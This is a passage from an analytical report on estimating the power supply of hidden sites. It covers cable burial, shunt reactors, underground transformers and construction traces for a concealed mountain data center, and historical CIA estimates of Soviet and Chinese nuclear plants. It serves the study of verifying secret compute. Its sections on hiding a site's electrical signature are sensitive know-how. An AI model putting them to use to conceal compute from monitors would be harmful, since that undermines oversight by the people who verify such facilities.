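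A new shunt reactor at a rural substation with no new overhead line may be a sign that a long cable starts there. But the reactor may also be a long way from the cable. For the new Dinorwig circuits, National Grid considered putting one either at Pentir, where two of the circuits end, or at Wylfa, on the island of Anglesey.

Charging current can also mislead anyone who measures the magnetic field to estimate a load. For example, if a 150 MW site is at the end of 30 km of 275 kV cable with no reactors, the charging power is 150 Mvar. A sensor near the grid end would show 315 amps with the site idle and only 445 amps at full load. An observer who mistook the idle reading for an ordinary load would estimate that the site was using about 150 MW.

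### Direct current, gas-insulated lines and cost

A direct-current cable charges once and then stays charged, so it avoids this limit. It also needs two conductors instead of three. But the public grid runs on alternating current, so the operator has to build one converter station at the grid end and another at or near the site. Ramboll's figures imply that the converters for a 2 GW link cost about £1.4 billion, whatever its length. Developers of British offshore wind farms face the same choice and have generally used alternating current for offshore distances up to about 120 km. A hidden site would rarely need a longer cable.

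A computing site inside a coastal mountain could get its power through a submarine cable. Teague and colleagues consider a direct-current cable for 150–200 MW well within proven engineering. But they estimate that only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay power cables, and most commercial ships broadcast their positions, so the work could be noticed.

Another option is a gas-insulated line, which is a conductor inside a sealed metal tube filled with an insulating mixture of nitrogen and sulfur hexafluoride (SF6). It can carry more current than a cable and can run through a tunnel, which would suit the last stretch into a mountain. National Grid considered gas-insulated lines for Dinorwig but rejected them because it expected higher construction costs and wasn't confident that a version without SF6, a powerful greenhouse gas, would be ready (*Dinorwig-Pentir Cables*, 2019).

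Ramboll compared the cost of building a high-capacity connection by several methods. These figures are for 400 kV and a distance of 20 km:

| Connection | Build cost per MW per km | Multiple of overhead line |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead line | £499 | 1 |
| Alternating-current cable, laid with a plow | £2,717 | 5.4 |
| Alternating-current cable in a trench | £4,127 | 8.3 |
| Alternating-current cable in drilled bores | £7,458 | 15 |
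| Direct-current cable in a trench, without converters | £2,211 | 4.4 |
| Direct-current cable in a trench, with converters | £37,211 | 75 |

The IET, a British engineering institution, puts the cost of buried cable at only about 4.5 times that of overhead line because it counts costs over the whole life of the connection, including maintenance and energy losses.

These multiples would matter to a utility but probably not to someone building a secret data center. The government study prices one 400 kV cable circuit, with about ten times the capacity that a 150 MW site needs, at £7.32 million per kilometer. Twenty kilometers would cost about £146 million, or roughly $200 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center analysis puts the typical capital cost at $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. At that rate, a 150 MW site costs $4.5 billion, and burying its supply adds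 less than 5%.

### What Dinorwig shows from outside

Dinorwig's original connection has two circuits of oil-filled cable, with water pipes between the cables to carry away heat. Water cooling lets engineers lay cables close together, but these systems typically need heat exchangers about every 3 km to cool the water, along with buildings for the pumps and fans. National Grid's *Statement of Reasons of the Acquiring Authority* (2021), its legal case for obtaining land rights, mentions five company buildings along the old route.

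The old cables have been unreliable. Joints failed in 2002, 2012 and 2013, and the two circuits were out of service for a total of 1,748 days in ten years. The company blames the joint failures on repeated heating and cooling as the station's output changes. A computing site with a steady load would put less of this strain on its cables. Repairs to a buried cable are conspicuous, because a crew may need two to six weeks to find and fix the fault and may have to dig a hole 30 meters long.

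Three plastic-insulated circuits are replacing the original two. Two of the new circuits run 10.9 and 12.1 km to Pentir substation, and the third runs 7 km to a compound where it joins an overhead line. Engineers switched on the first in January 2025, and National Grid announced in 2026 that the second was live.

A project like this requires many heavy deliveries. According to National Grid's *Key milestone as first new Dinorwig electricity cables powered up*, the first new circuit has three cables of 14 sections each and weighs about 1,500 tonnes. The weight per meter is plausible only if that figure covers all three cables, in which case the contractors had to bring in 42 sections of about 36 tonnes each.

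An observer who estimated Dinorwig's maximum output from its three circuits alone could get 2.6 times the true figure. British planners rate a 400 kV circuit with one large cable per phase at 1,595 MVA, so three could carry about 4,500 MW at a power factor of 0.95. The six transformers, at about 340 MVA each, would give a much better estimate of 1,940 MW at the same power factor, which is 12% too high. But they are in a hall deep inside the mountain, where the observer couldn't see them.

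### Substations in caverns and ordinary buildings

Outdoor substations are large partly because air is a mediocre insulator, so bare conductors at 400 kV have to be several meters apart. Gas-insulated switchgear encloses the conductors in metal housings full of pressurized gas, which reduces the gap to tens of centimeters.

Dinorwig has had gas-insulated switchgear in its cavern from the start. The first generation was so bulky that it left no room for another circuit. Modern equipment is much smaller, so the company can fit connections for three circuits into the same mountain. An observer who knew the size of a cavern could therefore still misjudge how much switchgear it held.

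Gas insulation does not shrink ordinary oil-filled transformers. ENGIE says Dinorwig's transformer hall is 160 meters long, 23 wide and 17 high. A 150 MW site with three 80 MVA transformers would need much less space, but the transformers would still have to reach the cavern through a tunnel. A transformer of Dinorwig's size typically weighs around 200 tonnes and has to travel on a special multi-axle trailer, over roads and bridges that can take the weight. An observer who saw that journey would have good evidence of a large electrical load, but the journey may last only a night or two. Smaller transformers are easier to move, and an operator could bring them in along with tunneling machinery.

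Once the transformers are inside, their heat adds little to the site's total. By the loss figures used earlier, the computers at a 150 MW site give off nearly 400 times as much. The site's ventilation or cooling water may reveal that something inside uses a lot of power, but it would not show how many transformers there are.

An indoor substation is weak evidence of concealment, because some operators put substations indoors at sites they aren't trying to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes buildings that may contain gas-insulated switchgear, medium-voltage equipment or transformers, particularly in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Operators may house the equipment this way to control the temperature or reduce noise. Epoch AI reports that substations in China are often inside rectangular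 buildings, with cables still coming out of them.

Putting the transformers underground makes the load harder to estimate, because an observer then has to rely on the capacity of the incoming line, which is usually a less precise guide. If the line is also underground, satellite images may show only a plain building.

### The marks that burial leaves

Most of the visible evidence comes from construction. The dimensions below are National Grid's figures for Dinorwig where it has published them, and otherwise come from its general guide.

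| Feature | Size | How long it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trench for one circuit | 1.3 m wide and 1.5 m deep, with up to 30 m open at a time | Until the crew fills it and moves on |
| Pits for drilling under a river | Two per crossing, about 1,750 square meters each | During construction |
| Main construction compound | Offices and storage beside Pentir substation | About six years |
| Joint bay, where cable sections meet | 3.5 m wide and 2.5 m deep | Permanent, but mostly buried |
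| Link box, for testing the cable near each joint | 85 × 35 × 30 cm, above ground | Permanent |
| Gap in woodland | At least 3 m on each side of the trench | Permanent |
| Sealing end compound, where 400 kV cable meets overhead line | About 30 × 80 m | Permanent |
| Head house of a deep cable tunnel | 16 × 16 m and 7 m high | Permanent |

The trench may be hard to spot, because contractors can dig and refill it in short sections. Much of the Dinorwig route lies under public roads, where the work could look like water main repairs and leaves only new asphalt visible. A trench across open country is more obvious. National Grid's *Installation of High Voltage Underground Cables* (2018) describes a fenced working strip wide enough to store the excavated soil. The strip is wider at joints. SSEN Transmission, the grid company for the north of Scotland, expects its joint bays for two 400 kV circuits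 to take up a width of about 45 meters.

A cable plow leaves less evidence. It cuts a groove, lays the cable or duct and closes the ground again in a single pass. Contractors told Ramboll that they cover about 1.5 km a day, so 20 km would take about two weeks without obstacles. In practice, roads, rivers and other buried services get in the way, and rock, which is likely to be common near a mountain site, has to be broken up first. A crew would still have to dig the joint bays.

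Someone on the ground could follow a buried cable by its link boxes. Sections of the new Dinorwig circuit average about 870 meters, so a walker who found two boxes would know roughly where to look for the next. The boxes are too small to identify in a satellite image, and an operator trying to hide a site could bury them.

Anyone who found the route could also measure the magnetic field. National Grid gives typical values of 24 microteslas directly above a 400 kV cable buried 0.9 meters deep, 0.9 microteslas 10 meters away and 0.2 microteslas 20 meters away. The field directly above the cable is stronger than that beneath a typical overhead line. If the cable runs under a public road, an observer could drive along it. Estimating the load would be harder than with an overhead line because the depth and spacing of the cables are hidden. The sheath also blocks the electric field, so the observer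 could not use Genscape's method to determine which way the power flows. Above a tunnel 25 meters down, the typical magnetic field is only 0.03 microteslas, which would be hard to distinguish from the fields of other sources.

The grid end is harder to disguise. If the cable branches off an overhead line, it needs a sealing end compound, with a heavy terminal tower and tall insulators where the cables come out of the ground. If it starts at a substation, the operator may need to add a bay, the set of switches and connections for one circuit. National Grid is extending Pentir substation in this way for the Dinorwig project. Satellite images taken over time could show the new bay, and an observer could then ask why no overhead line leaves it. An indoor substation would hide the new bay too.

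Written records can reveal details of underground lines that are not visible at the surface. In the published copy of its 2019 paper, National Grid blanked out the lengths and ratings of the Dinorwig circuits. By 2021 it had published the lengths to the nearest meter because it needed rights over other people's land. A government that already owned the land, or could take it, would not have this reason to publish them.

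### Burial at 10 MW, 150 MW and 1 GW

Burying the power line to a 10 MW site can remove the electrical clue almost completely. A utility could supply the site with one more 33 kV cable from a substation that already serves a town, and such cables are common under roads. A trench leading up an empty valley might attract attention until the grass grew back.

Burying the power line to a 150 MW site moves the evidence that the site exists and removes much of the evidence of its size. British wind farms show how far the evidence can move. Most of them generate 300 to 1,500 MW, and those with alternating-current connections typically have 5 to 35 km of underground cable on land, at 132 to 220 kV. A computing site could use the same equipment. The area within 30 km of a suspicious portal is about 2,800 square kilometers, but an analyst looking for the other end of the cable could search only the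 substations and high-voltage lines, since the cable has to start at one of them. Even then, the analyst might find only a new bay and a row of cable ends, which could serve a load of 150 MW or several times that. The transformers would be inside the mountain, since 150 MW can't travel far at 33 kV.

As Dinorwig shows, a 1 GW site could leave the mountainside bare except for its portals and cooling. Its power supply would be much harder to hide. The operator would probably want at least two 400 kV circuits, and cables longer than about 22 km would also need shunt reactors. Work on Dinorwig's three circuits began in 2021 and was still under way in 2026. The cables would also have to start at a substation with 1 GW of spare capacity, and few have that much. In 2015, National Grid had about 330 substations in the 275 and 400 kV network of England and Wales, few enough for an analyst to check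 each one for new equipment. If none had the capacity, the operator would have to strengthen the grid or build a power station nearby, and either would be a larger project than the cable.

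## Cold War estimates of power at secret atomic plants

In April 1959, Charles Reeves, an engineer at the CIA, estimated how much electricity three Soviet atomic sites in the Ural Mountains were using, starting from a censored picture in a Soviet magazine. He learned how close he had come after an American U-2 spy plane photographed two of the sites that July. Few people who estimate the power supply of a secret site ever find out. *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article by his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt that the CIA kept secret until 1994, describes the work.

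These plants were not inside mountains, and their power lines crossed open country, but American analysts couldn't visit them and had few photographs of the region. Like someone outside a buried data center, the analysts had to rely on what they could learn about the power supply.

### Why the CIA wanted megawatts

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. In the 1950s the main way to raise that share was gaseous diffusion. Compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the molecules that contain U-235 pass through slightly more often because they are lighter. Each stage raises the share only a little, so a plant needs thousands of stages, and the compressors run day and night. The American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew about 2,000 MW, according to a second article,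 Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*.

Lowenhaupt treats a plant's output as directly proportional to the power it consumes. An analyst who knew how much power the plants used could therefore estimate how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making.

Reeves was interested in three places. Verkh Neyvinsk, north of the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), had a gaseous diffusion plant. Kyshtym, to the south, was the main producer of plutonium, the other bomb material. Near Nizhnyaya Tura, farther north, was a closed area whose purpose the CIA didn't know.

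The Soviet government classified information about electricity in the Urals, censored articles about it and restricted travel. The CIA had only two serious studies of the network, both produced by German military intelligence in 1944. But Reeves could read technical Russian, and he had experience controlling the generation and flow of power for the Boston area at the Boston Edison Company.

### Reading the dispatchers' board

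In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the July issue of *Ogonëk*, an illustrated weekly. The photograph was of the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals grid. A large diagram on the wall consisted of boards, apparently one for each power station or substation, connected by lines. Someone had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off the edges of the diagram.

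Reeves thought the censors had probably removed anything useful. He had never seen a Russian control room, and he knew of nobody in America or Britain who could explain the symbols. Lowenhaupt kept arguing with him for days, and the arguments gradually broke the problem into separate questions:

- Did the diagram cover only the Sverdlovsk area or most of the Urals, and did it include stations in the neighboring provinces?
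- Did it show only 220 and 110 kV lines, or lines of 35 kV and below as well?
- Did north and south correspond to left and right, or was the layout as scrambled as it looked?
- Were the symbols only switches, or also transformers and generators, and did each of the three phases have its own symbol?
- Were the boards with many kinds of symbols power stations, and the simpler ones substations?
- Did the dots on the simpler boards mean transformers or switches?

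The answer to the last question determined Reeves's method. If the dots were transformers, he could estimate the flow through each main substation directly, but if they were switches, he would have to calculate it from the lines and the power stations connected to them.

He could check his guesses against a few facts. A British delegation had visited two large power stations in 1957 and counted five turbogenerators (steam turbines with the generators they drive) at one and eight at the other. He also had a press report about the eleventh and twelfth boilers at Nizhnyaya Tura, but this helped less because he didn't know how many boilers served each turbine.

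Reeves first identified the board for the Kama hydroelectric station, near Perm. Kama was unusual in having 24 small generators, and the board was long enough to hold them, but he recognized it by the arrangement of its lines, which he had seen in a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviet press had reported that two 220 kV lines ran from Kama to a substation called South, which served Sverdlovsk, so he could follow them across the picture to the South board. There they met a line from the South Urals power station. The South Urals board had eight generator symbols, matching the British count, and another board had the five he expected for the station north of Sverdlovsk.

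This answered several of the questions at once. The diagram covered the Urals and adjacent provinces, with north roughly at the left and east at the top. It showed mostly 220 and 110 kV lines.

Reeves needed three more months to understand the rest of the picture and another two to work out what it implied. He later estimated he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt suspects this was an undercount.

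Reeves got some of his material by luck. A short 1948 journal article described a plan to expand power in the Urals, and he guessed correctly that most of the expansion was for atomic plants. A Soviet book published in late 1958 to celebrate 40 years of electric power in the region included a diagram of the 1945 network. It also mentioned a ninth turbogenerator at Nizhnyaya Tura, which matched nine dots in the photograph. The CIA recovered two camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union. Reeves also found another copy of the *Ogonëk* picture, cropped slightly higher up, and from the extra strip he could infer a 220 kV substation at Verkh Neyvinsk.

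### The line that was 102 miles long

One discrepancy remained. The technical press reported two 220 kV lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one line reaching South substation from the north. The photograph had cut off the part of the diagram where the lines started.

Reeves couldn't locate South substation to within 20 miles. No prisoner or diplomat had reported a 220 kV line running north to south through Sverdlovsk, so he had to consider that "South" might be a cover name for the substation at the uranium plant. To find out, he plotted every report and photograph of a power line near Sverdlovsk on a large map.

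Balloon photographs showed that the South substation really was south of Sverdlovsk, so its name was not a cover. West of the city, the strip cleared for the lines from Kama was much farther south than Reeves had expected. The press had reported that another line, from South to the town of Kamensk, was 85 miles (137 km) long, which fit the map. A second balloon photograph showed a route between South and the town of Polevskoy. Reeves judged from the width of the gap in the trees that the route probably held two 110 kV lines and no 220 kV line.

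Reeves solved the problem of the missing line with the anniversary book, which stated that the first 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles (164 km) long and went into service in August 1951. He measured that distance along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. He then matched all the new line mileage that the press had reported for each quarter or year to distances on the map. Two lines ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to the uranium plant, and only one continued to Sverdlovsk.

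Photographs from another balloon, which had come down in the water off Iceland, later showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves and Lowenhaupt concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed to supply two customers, the uranium plant and the unidentified complex.

The censors had removed the plant's name from the diagram but allowed the length of its power line to be published. A single figure like this is useful only to someone who has already mapped most of the surrounding grid, and Reeves had spent most of his time doing that.

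### The estimates and the check from the air

Reeves presented his results in April 1959:

| Site | Estimated load | Range | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW | 850–1,150 MW | Analysis of U-2 photographs put the estimate about 10% too high |
| Plutonium reactor at Kyshtym | 150 MW | 105–195 MW | Clouds hid the site from the U-2 |
| Unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | No lower limit | The photographs confirmed the layout of its substations |

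If the first estimate was 10% too high, the true load was about 910 MW, well within the range Reeves gave. An error of 10% is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate for a yard with two 160 MVA transformers, where the upper limit of even the narrower range was more than three times the lower limit.

However, the check was also an estimate, made from U-2 photographs, and Lowenhaupt doesn't explain how the analysts calculated megawatts from them. If the analysts shared any of Reeves's assumptions, for example about how heavily Soviet engineers loaded their equipment, both figures could be wrong in the same direction. A stronger test would compare the figures with the plant's own records of electricity use or production. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* uses Russian sources to describe how the Soviet Union hid its atomic program, but gives no power or production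 figures for the plant. The photographs are better evidence for Reeves's deductions about the grid than for his power estimate, because anyone could compare his substations with the ones in the pictures.

The US National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) also supports his map, listing two single-circuit 220 kV lines between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh Neyvinsk. The report isn't fully independent, because it cites a June 1959 CIA report on the power available to atomic sites in the Urals, which may well have drawn on Reeves's work.

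The Kyshtym estimate is the most relevant to a 150 MW computing site, but nobody checked it. Reeves gave it twice the percentage error of the first estimate. Lowenhaupt doesn't say why, but the power supply was harder to isolate. Most of the power came from the Argayash power station, which also provided steam, and stations to the north, south and west could back up Argayash. The 1961 report gives Argayash a capacity of 300 MW, twice the load that Reeves assigned to the reactor.

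At the third site, the power estimate was a poor guide to what the plant did. Lowenhaupt writes that the complex turned out to make and store nuclear weapons. Bukharin lists it as a producer of highly enriched uranium until the late 1950s and a warhead assembly plant after that. Enrichment could explain a load of tens of megawatts much better than assembly could. Reeves's photograph dated from between mid-1957 and July 1958, and the U-2 flew over the site a year or two later, so the site's function may have changed between the two. Bukharin adds that in 1959 the U.S. government knew the site existed but not what it did.

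### Why Reeves used lines and power stations

Transformers are usually the better guide to a load, but Reeves couldn't make any out in the picture. He believed that the dots nearest the lines on the substation boards were switches, and U-2 photographs confirmed this. If he had counted them as transformers, he would have assigned transformer ratings to switches. The picture also left out one of the plant's substations.

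The lines alone would not have given him 1,000 MW either. He concluded that seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk. Lowenhaupt doesn't give their ratings, so the currents here are assumptions, put into the formula used earlier for a line's capacity:

| Lines | Assumed current | Capacity of one line | Combined capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 110 kV | 600 A | 114 MVA | 800 MVA |
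| Three at 220 kV | 800 A | 305 MVA | 914 MVA |
| All ten | | | About 1,700 MVA |

At a power factor of 0.95, the total is about 1,630 MW, more than 60% above his estimate.

Adding the lines' capacities together also assumes that they all bring power in. The three 220 kV lines were presumably the two from Nizhnyaya Tura and the one that continued to Sverdlovsk, and the Sverdlovsk line could have carried power away from the plant. If it carried away its full 305 MVA, the plant would have kept at most about 1,100 MVA from the other nine lines. The estimated load therefore depends heavily on which way power flowed in that one line.

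Reeves narrowed this down with what Lowenhaupt calls network theory. Lowenhaupt doesn't show the calculation, but the principles are standard. The power that enters a substation must equal the power that leaves it, apart from small losses. Where two lines of the same voltage connect the same two places, more power flows through the line with less reactance, usually the shorter one. An engineer who knows the power stations, the connections and the lengths of the lines can allow for the power used by ordinary customers along the way and look for a set of flows consistent with all of this information.

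The power stations are especially helpful because lines can't deliver more power than the stations generate. With the currents assumed above, the two lines from Nizhnyaya Tura could carry about 580 MW, but the 1961 report estimates the station's capacity at 550 MW. If the unidentified complex took 100 MW, no more than 450 MW was left for the uranium plant and other users. The report also describes an 800 MW station at Verkhniy Tagil as mainly serving the uranium plant. With that 100 MW excluded, the two stations could have supplied up to 1,250 MW, so a load of 1,000 MW would have taken 80% of that.

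This only tests plausibility, because Verkhniy Tagil may have grown since 1958 and other stations were also connected. Even so, it comes much closer to Reeves's estimate than the line ratings do.

To use generating capacity in this way, an observer needs to know the number and size of the generators, and it helps if the power stations have few other customers. The Urals suited Reeves because one station served two atomic sites and another served mainly one of them. A 150 MW data center on a dense modern grid would draw on dozens of power stations that also supply millions of other customers, so their capacities would reveal little about its load.

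### Subtracting everyone else's consumption

Another CIA group, the Electric Power Branch of the agency's economic research organization, estimated how much electricity a region generated and subtracted what the region's ordinary industry and population used. The remainder was its estimate of the atomic plants' consumption.

They worked in kilowatt-hours, the total energy used over a period, because the power use of ordinary factories varies. Reeves worked in megawatts. Converting between the two is easy when the load is constant. A constant load of 1,000 MW uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

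Lowenhaupt recalls considerable doubt among CIA managers that either method, or both together, would ever give reliable results. With subtraction, small percentage errors in two large numbers become a large percentage error in the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a region generates 5,000 MW on average and ordinary customers use 3,750 MW. The remainder is 1,250 MW, the same as the sum of Reeves's three figures. If each of the larger numbers has an independent error of 5%, the error in the remainder is about 310 MW, or 25%. That might be acceptable for all the atomic sites together, but it is about twice the load of a single 150 MW site.

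The remainder also doesn't show where the power was used. The 1961 report estimated that power stations in the Urals had a capacity of 6,500 MW. Its photo interpreters had been asked to search south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might account for the large amount of power there, but they found none in the cloud-free areas. The unexplained capacity could have supplied a secret plant or a factory hidden by clouds, or it could have been held in reserve.

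Near the town of Arti, the interpreters saw the traces of two probable 110 kV lines disappear under cloud. There were hints of a chemical plant, but their maps showed nothing that would need so much power, and they suggested that the power might have some undisclosed use. Two lines of that voltage could have supplied a 150 MW site, but they could also have supplied the chemical plant.

Unlike following lines, subtraction still works if the lines are underground. Burying a cable hides its route but doesn't change how much power the grid generates. An analyst would miss a site that ran on its own generators, unless the estimate of generation included them. For the Urals, the CIA eventually combined the two methods. Reeves and the economic analysts spent about a year on a history of the power supply to the atomic sites from 1947 to 1957, checking it reference by reference.

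### When the power is known but the output isn't

By 1965, American intelligence had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into Soviet gaseous diffusion plants, according to Bukharin, who cites a national intelligence estimate from that year. The power figures came from overhead images and analysis of the grid. In a similar document from 1954, the agencies had reported "only meager evidence" about this part of the program.

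Analysts were still very uncertain about how much enriched uranium the plants made. Output depends on a plant's power, how long it has been running and how much enrichment it achieves with each megawatt-hour. This efficiency depends on details such as the quality of the barriers, which nobody can see from outside. If an analyst knows the power to within 10% but the efficiency only to within 50%, the error in the output is about 51%. Even a perfect measurement of the power would reduce that error only to 50%.

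The operating time could be uncertain too. In August 1957 a U-2 photographed an atomic complex near Tomsk, in Siberia. The photographs showed a power station of about 400 MW, a grid connection that supplied more power, and a diffusion plant about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge. If power rises in proportion to size, the plant would have used about 330 MW. The photographs couldn't show when the plant had started operating, and the CIA got much of the timetable the following spring from a defector who had worked there as a soldier in a construction brigade.

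The first convincing evidence of what the Tomsk site did came from a fur hat that a CIA officer obtained in 1956 from an ethnic German who had recently lived in the city. Laboratory analysis found traces of slightly enriched uranium on the outside of the hat, so Lowenhaupt chose a uranium enrichment plant as the U-2's target before he had seen any of the equipment.

Reeves later helped to estimate the efficiency of a reactor at the same complex that made plutonium and some electricity. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, Soviet delegates showed a film of the reactor and claimed that it turned 22% of its heat into electricity. Lowenhaupt describes in *Somewhere in Siberia* how Reeves searched his collection of Soviet engineering books and journals until he found a turbine that matched the ones in the film. Each of the station's three turbines would produce about 32 MW from low-pressure steam,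 and there was no sign of a high-pressure section. Reeves and a colleague concluded that the efficiency was 14%.

Measuring the power leaving the station would not have revealed how much plutonium the reactor made, because the analysts thought it could run in two ways. In one, cooling water would circulate in a closed loop, and the reactor would produce 700 MW of heat. In the other, fresh water would pass through once and leave as hot waste, and the reactor could produce 1,700 MW of heat and correspondingly more plutonium. It would generate 100 MW of electricity in both cases.

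A more serious failure involved the uranium plant that Reeves had studied. Engineers there were developing gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed so that the heavier molecules move toward the wall. Modern centrifuges need around 2% of the electricity that diffusion uses for the same enrichment, though early Soviet machines were presumably less efficient. A pilot plant started in 1957, a year before Reeves found his photograph. The first part of a much larger centrifuge plant was working by 1962, and the whole plant by 1964.

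American intelligence missed the change to centrifuges. In a July 1964 estimate, analysts judged large-scale production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so big. They had good evidence of those plants' power supply, but anyone who converted the site's megawatts into enriched uranium at the old rate would have underestimated what it could make. Estimates of computing capacity can go wrong in the same way when chips improve.

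Soviet officials worked hard to keep their interest in centrifuges secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuges, returned to the West and patented a design. The Soviet managers regarded the design as theirs but didn't object, because a complaint would have revealed their interest.

The Soviet Union was less successful at hiding the plants themselves, although it built them in forests, left their towns off maps and banned flights over them. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, wanted to move the planned plutonium complex from a river to a lake near Kyshtym. The river site would have needed cooling towers, and he feared that their steam would reveal it in winter. A lake could absorb the heat without towers. Others objected that pilots could navigate by the lake, but he replied that the area had many lakes of a similar shape.

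By 1965, according to Bukharin, US intelligence had nevertheless identified every Soviet center that produced bomb material, including the one inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk. It apparently missed some research institutes and factories that made non-nuclear parts, which were in ordinary cities and had no distinctive features.

### Lanzhou and a plant without electricity

Electricity supply also influenced American judgments about China's first uranium enrichment plant, at Lanzhou. In September 1959, aerial photographs showed a long diffusion building of Soviet design that looked nearly finished from outside. After China's first nuclear test, Thomas Hughes (1964) reviewed the evidence for the US Secretary of State in *The Chinese Test*. He wrote that the plant couldn't have been operating in 1959 because it had no electric power. The lack of power was strong evidence because the building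 was in plain view and a diffusion plant needs a lot of electricity to run.

By 1963 the evidence was harder to interpret. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, an intelligence estimate from that year that the State Department later published, describes two transmission lines from a power station in the city, one of them apparently complete. The plant had a new substation, but workers had installed only two of a probable 38 transformers beside the main building. The estimate concluded that the plant couldn't make weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and more likely wouldn't until 1968 or 1969.

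The analysts based that conclusion mainly on floor space, because they believed that producing weapon-grade uranium would require a building at least twice as large. They could tell from the transformers that the plant wasn't ready in June 1963, but not how soon it would be. When an aircraft photographed it again in September, Hughes writes, it looked complete from outside, although analysts still judged that it wasn't running. As late as August 1964, another estimate in the State Department's records described the plant as incomplete.

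China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. The analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used U-235. Hughes therefore had to consider whether China had a second diffusion plant that nobody had found. The available photographs didn't rule one out, but it would need about 100 MW. He applied a form of the subtraction method to the whole country and found that load hard to reconcile with what the United States knew about the Chinese grid and its customers.

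The Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex* states that the known plant at Lanzhou had simply started sooner than expected. By its account, US intelligence estimated that the plant had about 100 MW available, based on the transformers at its substation and the apparent surplus at the city's power station. The size of the cooling towers was consistent with this figure. The power estimate may have been sound, even though the forecast of the plant's start date, which was based on floor space, was wrong by at least two years.

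## What power supplies revealed about nuclear sites inside mountains

The diffusion plant at Lanzhou stood in the open, so American analysts could compare its transformers with the size of the building beside them. Analysts can't make that comparison when a plant is inside a mountain. The closest real cases are four known or suspected nuclear sites: Zheleznogorsk in the Soviet Union, Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain in Iran, and Kumchang-ri in North Korea. No published evidence shows that a power line or substation first drew attention to any of them, and one likely reason is that such sites can run on very little electricity.

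### Two lines into the mountain at Zheleznogorsk

In 1950 the Soviet Union began building a plutonium plant inside a mountain near the Yenisey River in Siberia. The closed city that served it, then called Krasnoyarsk-26, is now Zheleznogorsk. American analysts called the complex Dodonovo, after a nearby town.

The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) reports that the complex drew electricity from the Krasnoyarsk grid. The main substation, probably under construction in 1956, supplied several areas, including the underground one. Two 35 kV lines also ran to the underground area from another substation.

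The interpreters gave no figure for the load. If each of the two lines could carry 400 amps, which is plausible, together they could deliver about 46 MW at a power factor of 0.95. The site's total supply could have been higher, because the main substation also supplied the underground area, but the report gives neither the voltage nor the number of those connections.

Even an exact figure for the plant's electricity use would have been a poor guide to its plutonium output. A reactor's plutonium production depends on how much heat it generates, while its electricity goes mainly to pumping cooling water. The last three Siberian production reactors, one of them at Zheleznogorsk, each had a licensed power of 1,600 MW of heat, according to von Hippel and Bunn's *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors*. If the cooling water warms by 70°C, such a reactor needs about 5.5 cubic meters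 of it a second. Pumps that are 75% efficient and raise the water's pressure by ten atmospheres would then draw about 7 MW, less than half a percent of the reactor's heat output.

A 150 MW computing site would release less than a tenth as much heat as one of these reactors but draw about 20 times as much power. The reactors also generated a modest amount of electricity for local grids, so a sensor on a line outside the mountain could have shown power flowing in or out.

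It is unclear what first led American intelligence to the site. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes a CIA report from someone who was at the plant in mid-1957, possibly a returned German prisoner of war. The source said that the installations were entirely underground and that great heat rose from an elevator shaft.

The heat looks like evidence of a large load, but the plant didn't start making plutonium until 1958. It may have come from construction machinery or heating pipes. (Photo interpreters later traced steam pipes from a heating plant to one of the railroad tunnels, and thought the heating plant might have been under construction in 1956.)

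The workers who built the sites could also have leaked information. According to Bukharin, there were more than 27,000 prisoners at Zheleznogorsk in 1953. The Soviet authorities sent prisoners who had built nuclear sites to finish their sentences in remote northern camps, so that they couldn't easily pass on what they knew.

Analysts knew where the complex was and how it got its power, but they didn't know what every part of it did. In 1970 the interpreters still couldn't identify the purpose of two walled groups of buildings on the surface, although they could see the cranes and railroad cars. The site's three reactors used graphite, but in the early 1990s some Western analysts still believed they used heavy water.

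### Fordow before and after its exposure

Fordow, near the Iranian city of Qom, is a uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Albright and Faragasso write in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that Western intelligence discovered it several years after construction began, and that Western leaders revealed it in September 2009. They don't explain how the agencies found it. The plant's power supply may have been a clue, but no published account shows that it was.

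Outside analysts relied on tunnels as clues. *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009), published by the Institute for Science and International Security on the day of the announcement, proposed two candidate sites, both inside military compounds 30 to 40 km from Qom. The northeastern one was Fordow. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported that public satellite images show work there as early as 2004, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects declared nuclear sites, has images from 2002.

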